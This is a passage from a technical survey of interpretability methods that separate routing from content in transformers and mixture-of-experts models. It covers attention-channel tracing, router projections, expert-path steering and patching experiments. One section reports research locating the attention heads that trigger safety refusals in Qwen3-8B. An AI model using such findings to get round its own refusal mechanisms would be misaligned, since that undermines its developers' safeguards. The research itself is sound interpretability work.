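c(t,i)   = Σ_k ( x(t)·p_k ) σ_k ( r_k·x(i) ) / √d
```

Each channel k has one direction p_k for the query side, one direction r_k for the key side, and a strength σ_k. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) found that the features this model's heads use to communicate often occupy only a few of these channels.

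Franco and Crovella (2025) turned this into a tracing method, attention-causal communication (ACC), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. For a head that attends to some position, ACC looks for a small set of earlier components and a small set of channels such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written into those channels. This takes one run of the model.

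To deal with competition, ACC replaces the softmax with a linear measure called relative attention, which is the score at a position minus the average score at all the others. Relative attention is positive whenever a position gets more than an even share of the attention, but it is only a rough substitute for the softmax. For example, if a position scores 3 and its two competitors both score 0, its relative attention is 3 and its weight is 0.91. If the competitors score 3 and −3, its relative attention is still 3, but its weight is only 0.50.

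The method can also explain attention to positions with nothing useful to read. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella describe "control signals" that cause heads to attend to such positions. In GPT-2 these signals are at the position the heads attend to, while in Gemma-2 2B they are at the position the heads attend from.

A successor, ACC++, works with the softmax itself. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe how it explains one attention weight:

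1. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. It splits each output again by channel, so that every candidate signal is one component writing in one direction.
3. It ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
4. It removes the highest-ranked candidates one by one, recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

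The integrated gradients follow a path from all-zero scores, which make attention even, to the actual scores. This avoids the vanishing gradients that occur when attention is saturated.

ACC++ also handles repeated information better. On the key side, it removes a signal from every position. If two mentions of a name carry the same signal, both lose it, so attention weight can't simply shift from one mention to the other.

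Franco and colleagues tested the method mainly on a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", and the right answer is "Mary". These are the average numbers of edges in the circuits that the two methods found:

| Model | ACC | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |

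The smaller circuits overlapped with those from earlier research about as much as ACC's did, so most of the extra edges were probably noise. Their size depends on the threshold. For this task, Franco and colleagues set it at 2.5 times an even share of the attention, which is a weight of 0.125 when a head can read 20 positions. They chose this value from the distribution of attention weights and have no general rule for setting it.

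An explanation in terms of channels is useful only if people can tell what the channels mean. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the 40 pieces of text where it was strongest. A judge model then used the description to try to separate 20 of those pieces from 20 random ones. It did significantly better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. Beating chance is a weak test, so even the descriptions that passed may not be very accurate. Singular vectors may not be the best way to divide up the space. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, used a different method to split it, also into a few dimensions at a time, and found interpretable components in large language models.

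Some of the signals with clear descriptions are informative. One head in GPT-2 small copies the right name to the end of the sentence, whichever name comes first. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and the copying head attends to "Kelly" because of this mark. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first item, so the mark doesn't help, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. The head attends to the right name in both cases but uses different signals, and an average over both kinds of prompt would hide this difference.

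ACC++ also handles rotated queries and keys. It applies the rotation to the residual stream before splitting it up, so the candidates add up to the correct score. It still doesn't give position separate credit, because every candidate already includes the rotation. If an MLP wrote the signal that caused a head to attend somewhere, ACC++ identifies the MLP but doesn't trace what caused it to write the signal.

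### Following credit through queries, keys and values

Chen and colleagues built Unpack on their view of every component as a lookup. The method starts with each component's contribution to the predicted word and passes this credit backward through attention heads and MLPs until it reaches the input. At an attention head, it first divides the credit among the positions that the head read from. It then splits each position's share into three equal parts: one for the components that wrote the information in the key, one for those that wrote the information in the query, and one for those that wrote the value.

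In the two-position head, where the output has a credit of 3, the second value is 0 and the first position gets everything. The three methods then divide the credit like this:

| Destination | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Unpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the first position | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Key at the first position | 0 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Query | 0 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Lost at the softmax | 0 | 1.09 | 0 |

Because Unpack doesn't use slopes, the credit for queries and keys can't vanish when attention is saturated or when two positions carry the same information. But the equal split is a convention, like the half rule, and queries and keys together get two thirds of the credit at every head, even when a different attention pattern wouldn't have changed the output. Unpack divides the key's share according to what each component added to the raw score, so a component that raises every score equally gets credit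 for a pattern it didn't affect.

Chen and colleagues ran Unpack on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts of the Mary-and-John kind. They compared the full version with one that passes all credit back through the keys:

| Result | Keys only | Keys, queries and values |
|---|---|---|
| Right name has more credit than the first mention of the wrong name | 78% | 99% |
| Right name has the most credit of all tokens | 21% | 97% |
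| The same, ignoring the start token | 58% | 98% |

The full version is clearly better, but the comparison does not include a version that traces only the values, as CP-LRP does. The model answers by copying a name, so the values might account for most of the improvement. The table therefore shows that tracing the keys alone is not enough, but it does not show how much tracing the keys and queries adds to tracing the values.

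Another test is less vulnerable to this problem. Chen and colleagues used Unpack to find which words favor the wrong name, which appears twice in each prompt. If credit only reflected copying, both mentions should get plenty of it. The first got 22% of the positive credit and the second only 7%. In similar prompts where no name is repeated, the name in the second mention's place got 24% for predicting itself. The second mention's low credit fits earlier research on GPT-2 small, which found that the second mention triggers heads that suppress the repeated name. The first mention also got more credit than the second in Pythia models of five sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters.

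When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum enormously inflates their shares of the credit, so Unpack sets a minimum for the divisor. On ten prompts, the right name got more credit than the second mention of the wrong name only half the time without this minimum, but every time with a moderate one.

Chen and colleagues also checked the scores that Unpack gives to connections between components. In the Pythia models, they cut single components off from all later attention layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the scores and this drop in performance was between 0.72 and 0.86. This is evidence for the scores but not for the equal split into three branches, because the scores don't use that split.

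Unpack labels every step of a path as running through a key, a query or a value. Earlier research on GPT-2 small predicted that the heads that detect a repeated name pass this information to the suppressing heads as values, and that the suppressing heads then influence the queries of the heads that copy a name. Unpack ranked the expected heads at or near the top for both steps in at least 95% of cases. The ranking included only the predicted type of connection for each step, because MLPs and early heads otherwise receive a lot of credit just from having so many paths through them. The labels show that the repetition of a name is content when the suppressing heads read it, and becomes a control signal when their output enters the queries of the copying heads.

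## Does a mixture-of-experts router make the separation exact?

An attention score depends on two positions, whereas a mixture-of-experts router's scores are a linear function of the state at one position. This linearity lets Ye and colleagues separate the part of that state that can affect the choice of experts from the part that can't.

### The visible part and the blind part

The router's weight matrix W_r has one row per expert, and each logit is the dot product of that row with the state h. A direction at right angles to every row therefore adds nothing to any logit. A singular value decomposition finds these directions without any training:

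```
W_r       = U Σ Vᵀ
P         = V Vᵀ
h_visible = P h
h_blind   = h − P h
W_r h     = W_r h_visible,   because W_r h_blind = 0
```

The columns of V span the *row space*, which contains every weighted sum of the rows, and P projects the state onto it.

Suppose the state is (3, 1, 5, 1) and there are two experts, A with the row (3, 0, 0, 0) and B with the row (0, 3, 0, 0). The logits are 9 and 3. The visible part is (3, 1, 0, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5, 1). Changing the 5 to 500 leaves both logits the same.

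The visible part is small, because the row space can't have more dimensions than there are experts. In the six models that Ye and colleagues studied, it takes up at most 1 to 6% of the state's dimensions. Even some changes within the visible part have no effect on routing. Adding 1 to each of the first two entries in the example raises both logits by 3, which changes neither the choice of expert nor the softmax weights.

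### What the two parts predict

Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the top-ranked expert from each part of the state. These are the approximate accuracies:

| Part of the state | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 99% | 35% |
| Blind | 67% | 65–75% |

They conclude that the control signal is short-lived. In their account, experts transform the content at one layer, which prepares the control signal for the next.

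The 99% mainly confirms that the projection works, since the visible part contains everything that determines the logits. The 67% is more surprising, because the blind part can't affect the current choice. The two parts are at right angles, but they still vary together from token to token because both reflect the same text. So a probe can succeed on a part of the state that doesn't affect the choice, and the blind part's success at the next layer doesn't prove that it has a causal role either.

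In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the visible part is also much smaller than the blind part, with at most 128 dimensions compared with at least 1,920. If the next router's row space were unrelated to this one's, about 94% of what it reads would come from the current blind part by chance, even if the experts in between did nothing. A comparison with random 128-dimensional subspaces of the state would show whether the visible part carries unusually little information about the next layer.

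Another of their results has the same problem. Between adjacent layers, the blind parts are very similar (a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.90 through most of the network), while the visible parts are much less similar. But each layer has its own projection. If the state didn't change and the two row spaces were unrelated, the blind parts in Qwen3 would have a similarity of about 0.94 and the visible parts about 0.06. The measurement therefore shows that successive routers read different directions, but it is weaker evidence that the model rewrites the information along those directions.

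### Expert paths

Single experts are hard to interpret. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predict when a given expert runs, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 topics. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert's features covered 11.3 topics on average, compared with about 16.6 for features picked at random. One expert responded to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs".

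An expert path can be much more specific than the experts on it. Suppose one expert handles code and cooking, and an expert in the next layer handles cooking and medicine. A token routed to both is probably related to cooking.

Ye and colleagues recorded the top-ranked expert at each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. Each layer has 32 experts, so a token can take about 35 trillion possible paths through these layers. Tokens that shared a path often had related meanings. For example, "overseas" shared a path with two Chinese words for it, and "cholesterol" and "sugar" shared another with "grasa", the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon takes different paths depending on whether it marks a type in Python code, introduces a list or separates hours from minutes.

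Tokens that agree on all nine experts must have similar visible parts, so it is no great surprise that the groups make sense. A second test is more informative. At each layer, Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters using only the visible part, only the blind part, or the full state. They then grouped the tokens that stayed together through all nine layers and counted how many different tokens appeared in a sample of ten from each group:

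| Basis for the clusters | Different tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Visible part | 4.3 |
| Blind part | 1.1 |
| Full state | 1.4 |

In all three cases, at least 95% of the groups were interpretable according to an automated rating, so the visible part doesn't produce more coherent groups. But it groups different words with a similar function, whereas the blind part mostly groups repetitions of one word. This fits the finding that language, word identity and position are mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. However, any small slice of the state might not preserve the exact word, so random slices would be a useful control here too.

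Routing depends partly on the current token. Lasy and colleagues used only that token to predict which experts would run. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall and would be about 0.22 for a method that always predicted "yes". Predictions from the token scored 0.56 at a late layer of OLMoE but only 0.30 at a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b. Predictions from sparse autoencoder features scored 0.74 and 0.73, respectively. How much routing depends on the token may therefore vary by model.

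### Where the separation stops being exact

The derivation guarantees only that the blind part can't change the router's logits at its own layer. Ye and colleagues suggest that changing the control signal could steer the choice of experts "without corrupting content". But the experts also process this visible part, so changing it also changes their input. Removing it and measuring the change in output would combine its effect on the choice of experts with its effect as their input.

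Normalization causes a second problem. Ye and colleagues describe h as the residual stream before the MLP, and their derivation doesn't mention normalization. In the models they studied, the router reads a normalized copy of the residual stream. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, write out this step:

```
r = W_r ( γ ⊗ h / RMS(h) )
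```

RMS(h) is the root mean square of the state's entries, and γ is a learned scale for each entry. If h in the derivation is the normalized copy, the split is exact for that copy. If h is the raw residual stream, the projection should use the row space of W_r with its columns rescaled by γ. More importantly, RMS(h) depends on both parts, so a larger blind part shrinks every logit.

In the example with experts A and B, the RMS of (3, 1, 5, 1) is 3, so the logits without γ are now 3 and 1. If both experts run, their gate weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the blind part then grows from (5, 1) to (9, 3), the RMS rises to 5, the logits fall to 1.8 and 0.6, and the gate weights become 0.77 and 0.23.

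Expert A still ranks first, since all the logits shrink by the same factor. But some routers add a fixed bias to each logit. If only one expert runs and B has a bias of 1.5, the router selects A before the change, when the scores are 3 for A and 2.5 for B, and B after it, when they are 1.8 and 2.1. The blind part of the residual stream can therefore alter the gate weights and, if the router adds a bias, the choice of expert.

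A projection onto the wrong row space would probably lose more information, so the 99% accuracy suggests that Ye and colleagues did use the normalized copy, or that γ varies little. Either would make the mathematics hold. But a component in an earlier layer writes to the raw residual stream, so even if it writes only in blind directions, it can still affect the gate weights by changing the divisor.

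### Tracing a router logit to its sources

The separation also holds for only one layer at a time. What an expert writes as content stays in the residual stream, where later routers can read it. Because the residual stream is a running sum, Li and colleagues can divide a router logit among everything that contributed to the sum:

```
logit of expert n = w_n · N(token embedding)
                  + Σ w_n · N(output of each attention layer so far)
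                  + Σ w_n · N(output of each earlier expert layer)
```

Here w_n is the expert's row in W_r, and N multiplies by γ and divides by the RMS of the whole state. Li and colleagues hold this divisor fixed, as CP-LRP and AttnLRP do. The shares then add up to the logit, but no component gets credit for changing the divisor, so the method misses the effect in the last example.

A component that adds the same amount to every expert's logit has no influence on routing. Li and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence by how much the amount it adds varies across experts. In OLMoE, the token embedding influences routing mainly in the first two layers. From about the fifth layer on, earlier expert layers usually have more influence than attention layers. The other three models they tested show broadly the same pattern.

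An expert's output can help decide which experts run many layers later, though a few experts have far more influence than the rest. Li and colleagues set each layer 1 expert's contribution to later router logits in OLMoE to zero and checked how the ranking of the top experts changed in layers 5, 10 and 15. Only expert 9 had a large effect. A further ablation showed that it controls whether a particular expert in layer 4 runs, and that the two strongly influence later routing only when both are active.

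Editing a fact stored in an expert's weights also changes that expert's output, which can disturb routing in later layers. *MoEEdit* (2026) calls this "routing drift" and limits it by restricting each edit to directions that leave the expert's output unchanged on a set of inputs where the model's behavior should stay the same.

The variance of a component's shares doesn't show whether it changed the selection, because a small push matters only if an expert is close to the cutoff. Lasy and colleagues instead attribute the *routing margin*:

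```
margin of expert n = logit of n − the k-th highest logit among the other experts
```

Suppose a router runs two of four experts with logits 3, 2.5, 1 and 0. An expert's margin is its logit minus the second-highest logit among the other three, and the expert runs if its margin is positive. The first expert's margin is 3 − 1 = 2, and the third's is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. Each feature's credit is its strength times its effect on the margin, estimated from the gradient. A feature that raises all four logits equally gets no credit, which avoids the problem that QK attributions have with features that raise the score at every position. But the margin covers only whether an expert runs, not how much weight it gets.

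### Forcing tokens onto a path

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested whether paths matter for the output by forcing tokens onto chosen paths in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran tokens with a certain role or topic through the model and recorded which expert was most often ranked first at each layer. They then added a fixed bias to that expert's logit during generation. This put the target expert in the selection, and the router still picked the other seven.

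The bias acts only on the router, so at the first steered layer every expert gets its usual input. From the second steered layer on, the input has changed, so the total effect includes changes in content.

One experiment steered colons that mark a type in Python code onto the routing path of colons in clock times. Without steering, the model continued with types such as "float", and digits made up 8.7% of the characters. With steering, digits made up 79.2%. A random path with the same bias gave 1.8%, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the router in general. Outputs steered onto the clock-time path were mostly strings such as "188108824081" rather than times of day, so the path wasn't as specific to clock times as its label implies.

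Paths for topics had a subtler effect. Athmaram and colleagues built a path from Chinese words about religion and steered 60 neutral English prompts onto it. English words about religion became 7.1 times as likely as with a random path, and those on a second list, which they hadn't used to choose the path, became 12.4 times as likely. The Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the effect can't simply come from repeating the tokens used to build the path. A path for money also raised the probability of words about money, but the generated text contained no more of them than with a random path.

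Athmaram and colleagues think that formats appear in the text because they reinforce themselves. Once the model has written a digit, another digit becomes more likely. Steering only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 0.60, which supports this explanation.

The size of the effects may explain much of the difference. The religion path raised the probability of words about religion from about 0.1% to 0.8% per token. Even at the higher rate, only about one in seven 20-token texts would contain such a word. By contrast, in a test with 20 prompts, the clock-time path gave tokens typical of clock times a probability of 46%.

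Of the nine topics tested, religion and money had strong effects, law had a weak one, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. The nature path made words about nature less likely and words about religion more likely. Paths that group tokens by meaning therefore don't always control that meaning in the output.

### Selection or gate weight?

The bias also increases the target expert's gate weight. The top-ranked expert normally gets a weight of about 0.42, but steering raises the target's weight to about 0.96, leaving 0.04 for the other seven experts combined. The extra weight affects the output even when the target's rank doesn't change. With a bias of 6, the target already ranked first at every steered layer, yet raising the bias to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457.

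Athmaram and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by forcing the religion experts into the selection at several fixed weights. At a weight of 0.42, words about religion were 3.45 times as likely as without steering. The effect disappeared (0.95 times) at 0.125, which is an equal share for each of the eight experts. The model rescaled these weights to add up to one, so the experts received about 0.55 and 0.27. The stronger setting was therefore still somewhat above the normal weight of a top-ranked expert, and its effect on the second word list wasn't statistically significant.

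The effect depends on which expert gets the weight as well as on how large the weight is. Random experts had no such effect at any weight. At full steering, the religion path also had 3.7 times the effect of experts matched on how often they run, and 6.6 times the effect of experts matched on the size of their output.

A path written as a list of experts leaves out the gate weights, which are part of the control signal. Two tokens can go to the same experts with different weights and get different results. The gate weights are also the part of routing that the blind part can change through normalization.

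The results carry over only partly to other models. OLMoE doesn't rescale its gate weights, so the same bias more than doubled the sum of the weights, and the clock-time path had no effect. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the sum at its normal level, the share of digits rose from 0.043 to 0.281, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The religion path still didn't make words about religion more likely than in the unsteered model.

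### How much a single expert matters

Steering shows that a path can change the output, but not that the model relies on it in normal use. Athmaram and colleagues also removed one expert, in a single layer, that the model had selected without steering. The effect did not differ reliably from that of removing a matched expert outside the path.

Redundancy is a likely reason. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested six layers of OLMoE, removing the seven highest-weighted of the eight active experts from one layer at a time. The average next-token prediction loss rose by 0.431 for the last layer and by at most 0.083 for each of the other five. Even in the last layer, the median increase was below 0.02, so most of the increase came from a minority of tokens. This matches Yoon and colleagues' finding that swapping the experts in the last layer has little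 effect on most tokens.

Engmann and colleagues mainly asked whether routing statistics can identify the experts that matter, as methods for shrinking models often assume. They tested four statistics: how often an expert runs, the average size of its activation, how much its activation varies, and its average gate weight when it runs. For 200 tokens in each of five layers of three models, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the increases in loss.

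None of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model passed the test. The largest average difference was less than 0.23 standard deviations, and many differences had the wrong sign. With 200 tokens per combination, the experiment could have missed small effects, but a statistic that reliably picked out the important experts should have done better.

The gate weight for the token in question did little better. Engmann and colleagues report one significant result, a difference of 0.231 standard deviations in the last layer of OLMoE. But they had rejected a nearly equal result (0.222) for one of the four statistics because a second, rank-based test didn't confirm it at their corrected threshold. The OLMoE result fails by the same standard, since its rank-based test gave p = 0.019 and the corrected threshold was 0.01. The gate weight is evidently a poor guide to what happens when an expert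 is removed, even though it seems a natural measure of credit because it directly multiplies the expert's output.

Single experts can matter more in models with many narrow experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained small models with 1,024 experts per layer, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Five routing designs produced models of about equal quality, yet blocking a single expert associated with words about time lowered the probability of those words by 34%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, though this control is weak because a random expert is almost never among the four that run. But rewriting the output of an expert for place names nearly halved the probability of place names and changed nothing on unrelated prompts.

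In large models, the answer can differ even for the same kind of task. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) weakened a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one by adding noise to the subject of a factual statement. They then restored parts of the undisturbed run at the last position. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the output of layer 44 raised the preference by 0.90 logits, and one expert accounted for 51% of this, far more than the average for the other active experts.

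In Mixtral, which runs two of eight experts per token, the expert that Lu and colleagues singled out did worse than the other active expert, but the pair the router chose did better than other pairs from the same layer. They calculated each expert's contribution under the routing that actually occurred, so these results show what the experts supplied, not what would have happened if the router had chosen differently.

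## How can an experiment separate a routing effect from a content effect?

To learn what a different routing decision would have done, an experiment has to change the routing and keep the content fixed. This is hard across several layers of a mixture-of-experts model, because sending a token to different experts in one layer changes the content that reaches the next. It is easier in a single attention head, where the attention pattern and the values combine only at the end.

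The experiment needs two inputs with matching positions. Suppose a head reads from two positions, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 1 and −1 in the first run. Its output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. In the second run, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the values are 1 and −3, and the output is −2.2. Researchers save the patterns and values from both runs and then recompute the head's output with the two combinations that neither run produced:

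| | Values from run 1 | Values from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern from run 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Pattern from run 2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |

### Routing, content and their interaction

Write Δa for the change in the weights between the runs and Δv for the change in the values. The change in the output then has three terms:

```
o₂ − o₁ = Σ (a₁ + Δa)(v₁ + Δv) − Σ a₁ v₁
        = Σ Δa v₁  +  Σ a₁ Δv  +  Σ Δa Δv

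routing      −0.7 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1)  = −1.4
content       0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−2)  = −0.2
interaction  −0.7 × 0 + 0.7 × (−2)  = −1.4
```

The interaction is as large as the routing term because both changes affect the second position. The value at that position drops by 2, but its attention weight in the first run is only 0.1, so the drop has little effect on the output unless attention also moves there.

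The size of each effect also depends on which run serves as the reference. Swapping the values lowers the output by 0.2 when the first run's pattern is held fixed, but by 1.6 (from −0.6 to −2.2) when the second run's pattern is held fixed.

| Reference | Routing effect | Content effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Run 2 | −2.8 | −1.6 | −4.4 |
| Average of both | −2.1 | −0.9 | −3.0 |

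A researcher could truthfully report that routing had seven times the effect of content, or less than twice the effect, so a content effect means little unless the report says which pattern the experiment held fixed. Only the averages add up to the actual change of −3.0. Liang and colleagues use them in DeltaTrace, which splits the interaction equally, giving equal weight to changing the pattern first and changing the values first. This is reasonable but hides the interaction, so I would rather see all four outputs.

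Ignoring the interaction can cause large errors in real models. Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives*, replaced keys, values or both in two small Qwen2.5 models, leaving the query unchanged. They then predicted how much each joint replacement would change the model's preference for an answer. In all six combinations of model, task and layer, adding the separate effects of the keys and the values gave more than nine times the error of a prediction that included the interaction. In one combination, the average error was 0.108 without the interaction and 0.008 with it.

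The interaction is easy to miss when changes are small, and a gradient omits it. If the weights and values in the example move only a tenth of the way toward the second run, the routing and content terms shrink to a tenth of their full size (−0.14 and −0.02), while the interaction shrinks to a hundredth (−0.014).

The three terms are enough only if both inputs have the same positions. *ICL-R* (Qiu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts with and without worked examples, so it needs a fourth term for what a head reads directly from the examples. The examples also take some of the attention, so the weights on the other positions add up to less than one. The routing term then combines a shift of attention among those positions with an overall reduction in attention to them.

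### Swaps that predict different answers

A swap is most convincing when routing and content would lead to different answers. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) built such a test for looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. Each prompt lists links between the nodes of a graph, and the model has to follow them.

Suppose the model is at node C in the first run, and the list contains the link C→D, so the answer is D. In the second run, the model is at A, and the list contains A→B and C→E, so the answer is B. If the second run receives only the head's attention pattern from the first run, the head should look up C in the second run's list and find E. If it receives the head's whole output from the first run, the answer should be D.

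Both predictions mostly held. In small models trained on graphs, the pattern swap produced E in 77.8% of cases and the output swap produced D in 80.9%. In Ouro, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, the figures for a similar task in ordinary sentences were 71.1% and 93.8%. Since E was neither run's original answer, the pattern must have selected a record whose content came from the second run.

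A second experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to the full table of four outputs. They trained a linear layer that changes the model's internal state and thereby steers its next step. They then swapped attention patterns between steered and unsteered runs on the same input and counted how often the model gave the answer that the steering was meant to produce:

| Attention pattern | Everything else | Graph models | Ouro |
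|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Unsteered | 39.2% | 0 of 256 |
| Steered | Unsteered | 61.6% | 248 of 256 |
| Unsteered | Steered | 68.1% | 0 of 256 |
| Steered | Steered | 99.7% | 251 of 256 |

In Ouro, the steered pattern accounts for nearly the whole effect, whichever run is the reference. In the graph models, using the steered pattern in the unsteered run raises accuracy by 22.4 points, while steering everything else raises it by 28.9 points. Wu and colleagues rightly say that the pattern reproduces only part of the effect in these models. Everything else isn't purely content, since it includes the attention patterns in the model's other layer.

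A second run isn't always necessary, because an experimenter can set the attention pattern directly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that added a signal at one of ten positions and asked the model to name the position. The experiment then forced a few heads to put all their attention on a chosen position, without editing the values. When the results were averaged over several labeling schemes, all three models named the chosen position most often. However, such an extreme pattern may never occur naturally, which is a reason to prefer a pattern from a real run.

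Any swap can also change the output just by disturbing the model. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls to help account for this. One takes the replacement from a prompt with the same rule but different words, and the other makes the same swap in randomly chosen heads.

### Patching queries, keys and values

Swapping a pattern shows that it matters but not where it came from. *Path patching* traces it to an earlier head by changing only one route between the two heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, describes the procedure:

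1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an alternative prompt, and save the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the original prompt again with the earlier head's output from the alternative prompt. Keep all other heads at their original outputs, and save the query, key or value that now reaches the later head.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only that query, key or value, and measure the change in the model's answer.

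Replacing a query or a key tests for a routing effect on the later head, and replacing a value tests for a content effect. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) makes this distinction for every pair of positions by using separate connections for the query, key and value.

Testing queries, keys and values one at a time leaves out their interactions. Suppose a query changes from 1 to 3 and a key from 1 to 2. Their product, the attention score, rises by 5, from 1 to 6. Changing only the query would raise the score by 2, and changing only the key would raise it by 1, so the remaining 2 come from their interaction.

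Replacing keys is also difficult because several heads often share them. In the model that *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examines, four heads use each set of keys, so replacing a key would change the attention patterns of all four. The experiment instead recomputes one head's attention scores with the new keys and leaves the other three alone. Replacing a head's whole output also avoids the problem, but it doesn't separate the effect of the attention pattern from the effect of the values.

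These tests don't always find a routing effect. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how a model combines the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split. Three heads in an early layer carry information from the first piece, and replacing their outputs together closes 39% of the gap between two runs. Nearly all of this effect comes from value vectors, and replacing queries, keys or attention patterns changes almost nothing.

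A value can also carry a decision about what the model does next. *State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing* (2026) replaced keys or values at the word that tells a Qwen model which operation to perform, such as adding or subtracting. Replacing only the values transferred the choice of operation perfectly (a score of 1.0), while replacing only the keys left the score at 0.19. The heads that read this choice received it as content, even though it controlled the later computation.

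### Small contributions and large weights

Researchers can't swap every pattern in a large model, so they usually start with the components that look important. One common measure of importance is a component's direct effect on the output, which is how much its output changes the final logits, ignoring how later layers respond.

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, shows why this measure can miss routing components. The experiments compare sensitive prompts with matched harmless ones to find the heads that connect the detection of a sensitive topic to a refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the head that Frank calls the gate contributes less than 1% of the direct effect and ranks 292nd of 1,152 heads. ("Gate" here means a whole attention head that triggers later ones, not a number that multiplies a signal.)

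An interchange intervention gave clearer evidence. Frank swapped the activations of single heads between the two prompts and measured the gap in the probability the model assigned to a fixed continuation. Putting the harmless prompt's activation into the sensitive run closed 1.13% of this gap, and the reverse swap reproduced 0.34% of it. Both effects are small, but none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the data produced a combined result as strong. Removing the head also reduced the direct effects of five of the six later heads tested, which fits a trigger that influences the output mainly through other heads.

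Frank also tried a milder form of ablation, weakening one direction in each head's activation, and the gate ranked only sixth. In four pairs of models from the same family, the strongest single-head effect was always smaller in the larger model, while interchange still detected effects in models with more than 70 billion parameters. But in Qwen3-8B, Frank used interchange on only ten heads, which the weakening test had selected. The experiment therefore shows that interchange can reorder a list of candidates, but not that it finds heads ablation would have missed completely. In nine further models, the tests produced candidates but did not confirm that later heads depend on them.

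Interchange also replaces a head's attention pattern and content together. The gate attends to the relevant word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on matched prompts, so its effect could come from routing. Swapping only the attention pattern would test this.

A large attention weight can be misleading too. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied a model with 0.6 billion parameters in which each layer reads a weighted mixture of earlier states instead of their plain sum. The weights come from a softmax, so anyone can read off how much each layer takes from each source. Javadov removed one kind of source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer:

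| Source | Weight in attention layers | Drop after removal | Weight in MLPs | Drop after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Latest completed block of layers | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Current state | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

In the MLPs, the current state has more than twice the token embedding's weight but only a fifth of its effect. Removing a source changes nothing if the rest of the mixture supplies the same content, as with two mentions of the same name.

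Part of the mismatch may come from the measurements. The weights are averages over all layers, but nearly all of the embedding's effect in the MLPs came from the first third of the network. Javadov also measured the weights only at the final token, whereas the removals weren't limited to that token. The study used one trained model and one artificial retrieval task, in which the model picked the right answer from four choices 54% of the time. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a large weight as proof of importance.

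### When other heads compensate

The three terms describe a head's output exactly, but later heads can react to a swap before its effect reaches the answer. Suppose that, in the opening example, a backup head cancels half of any output below zero. The four results of 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and −2.2 become 0.8, 0.6, −0.3 and −1.1. The routing term is now −1.1, the content term is still −0.2, and the interaction has shrunk from −1.4 to −0.6. Routing's share of the total change rises from 47% to 58%, although the first head has not changed.

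Path patching prevents this by holding the other heads at their original outputs. It therefore measures the effect along one route, not what would happen if the model could respond normally. Self-repair in the attention softmax can hide effects in a similar way.

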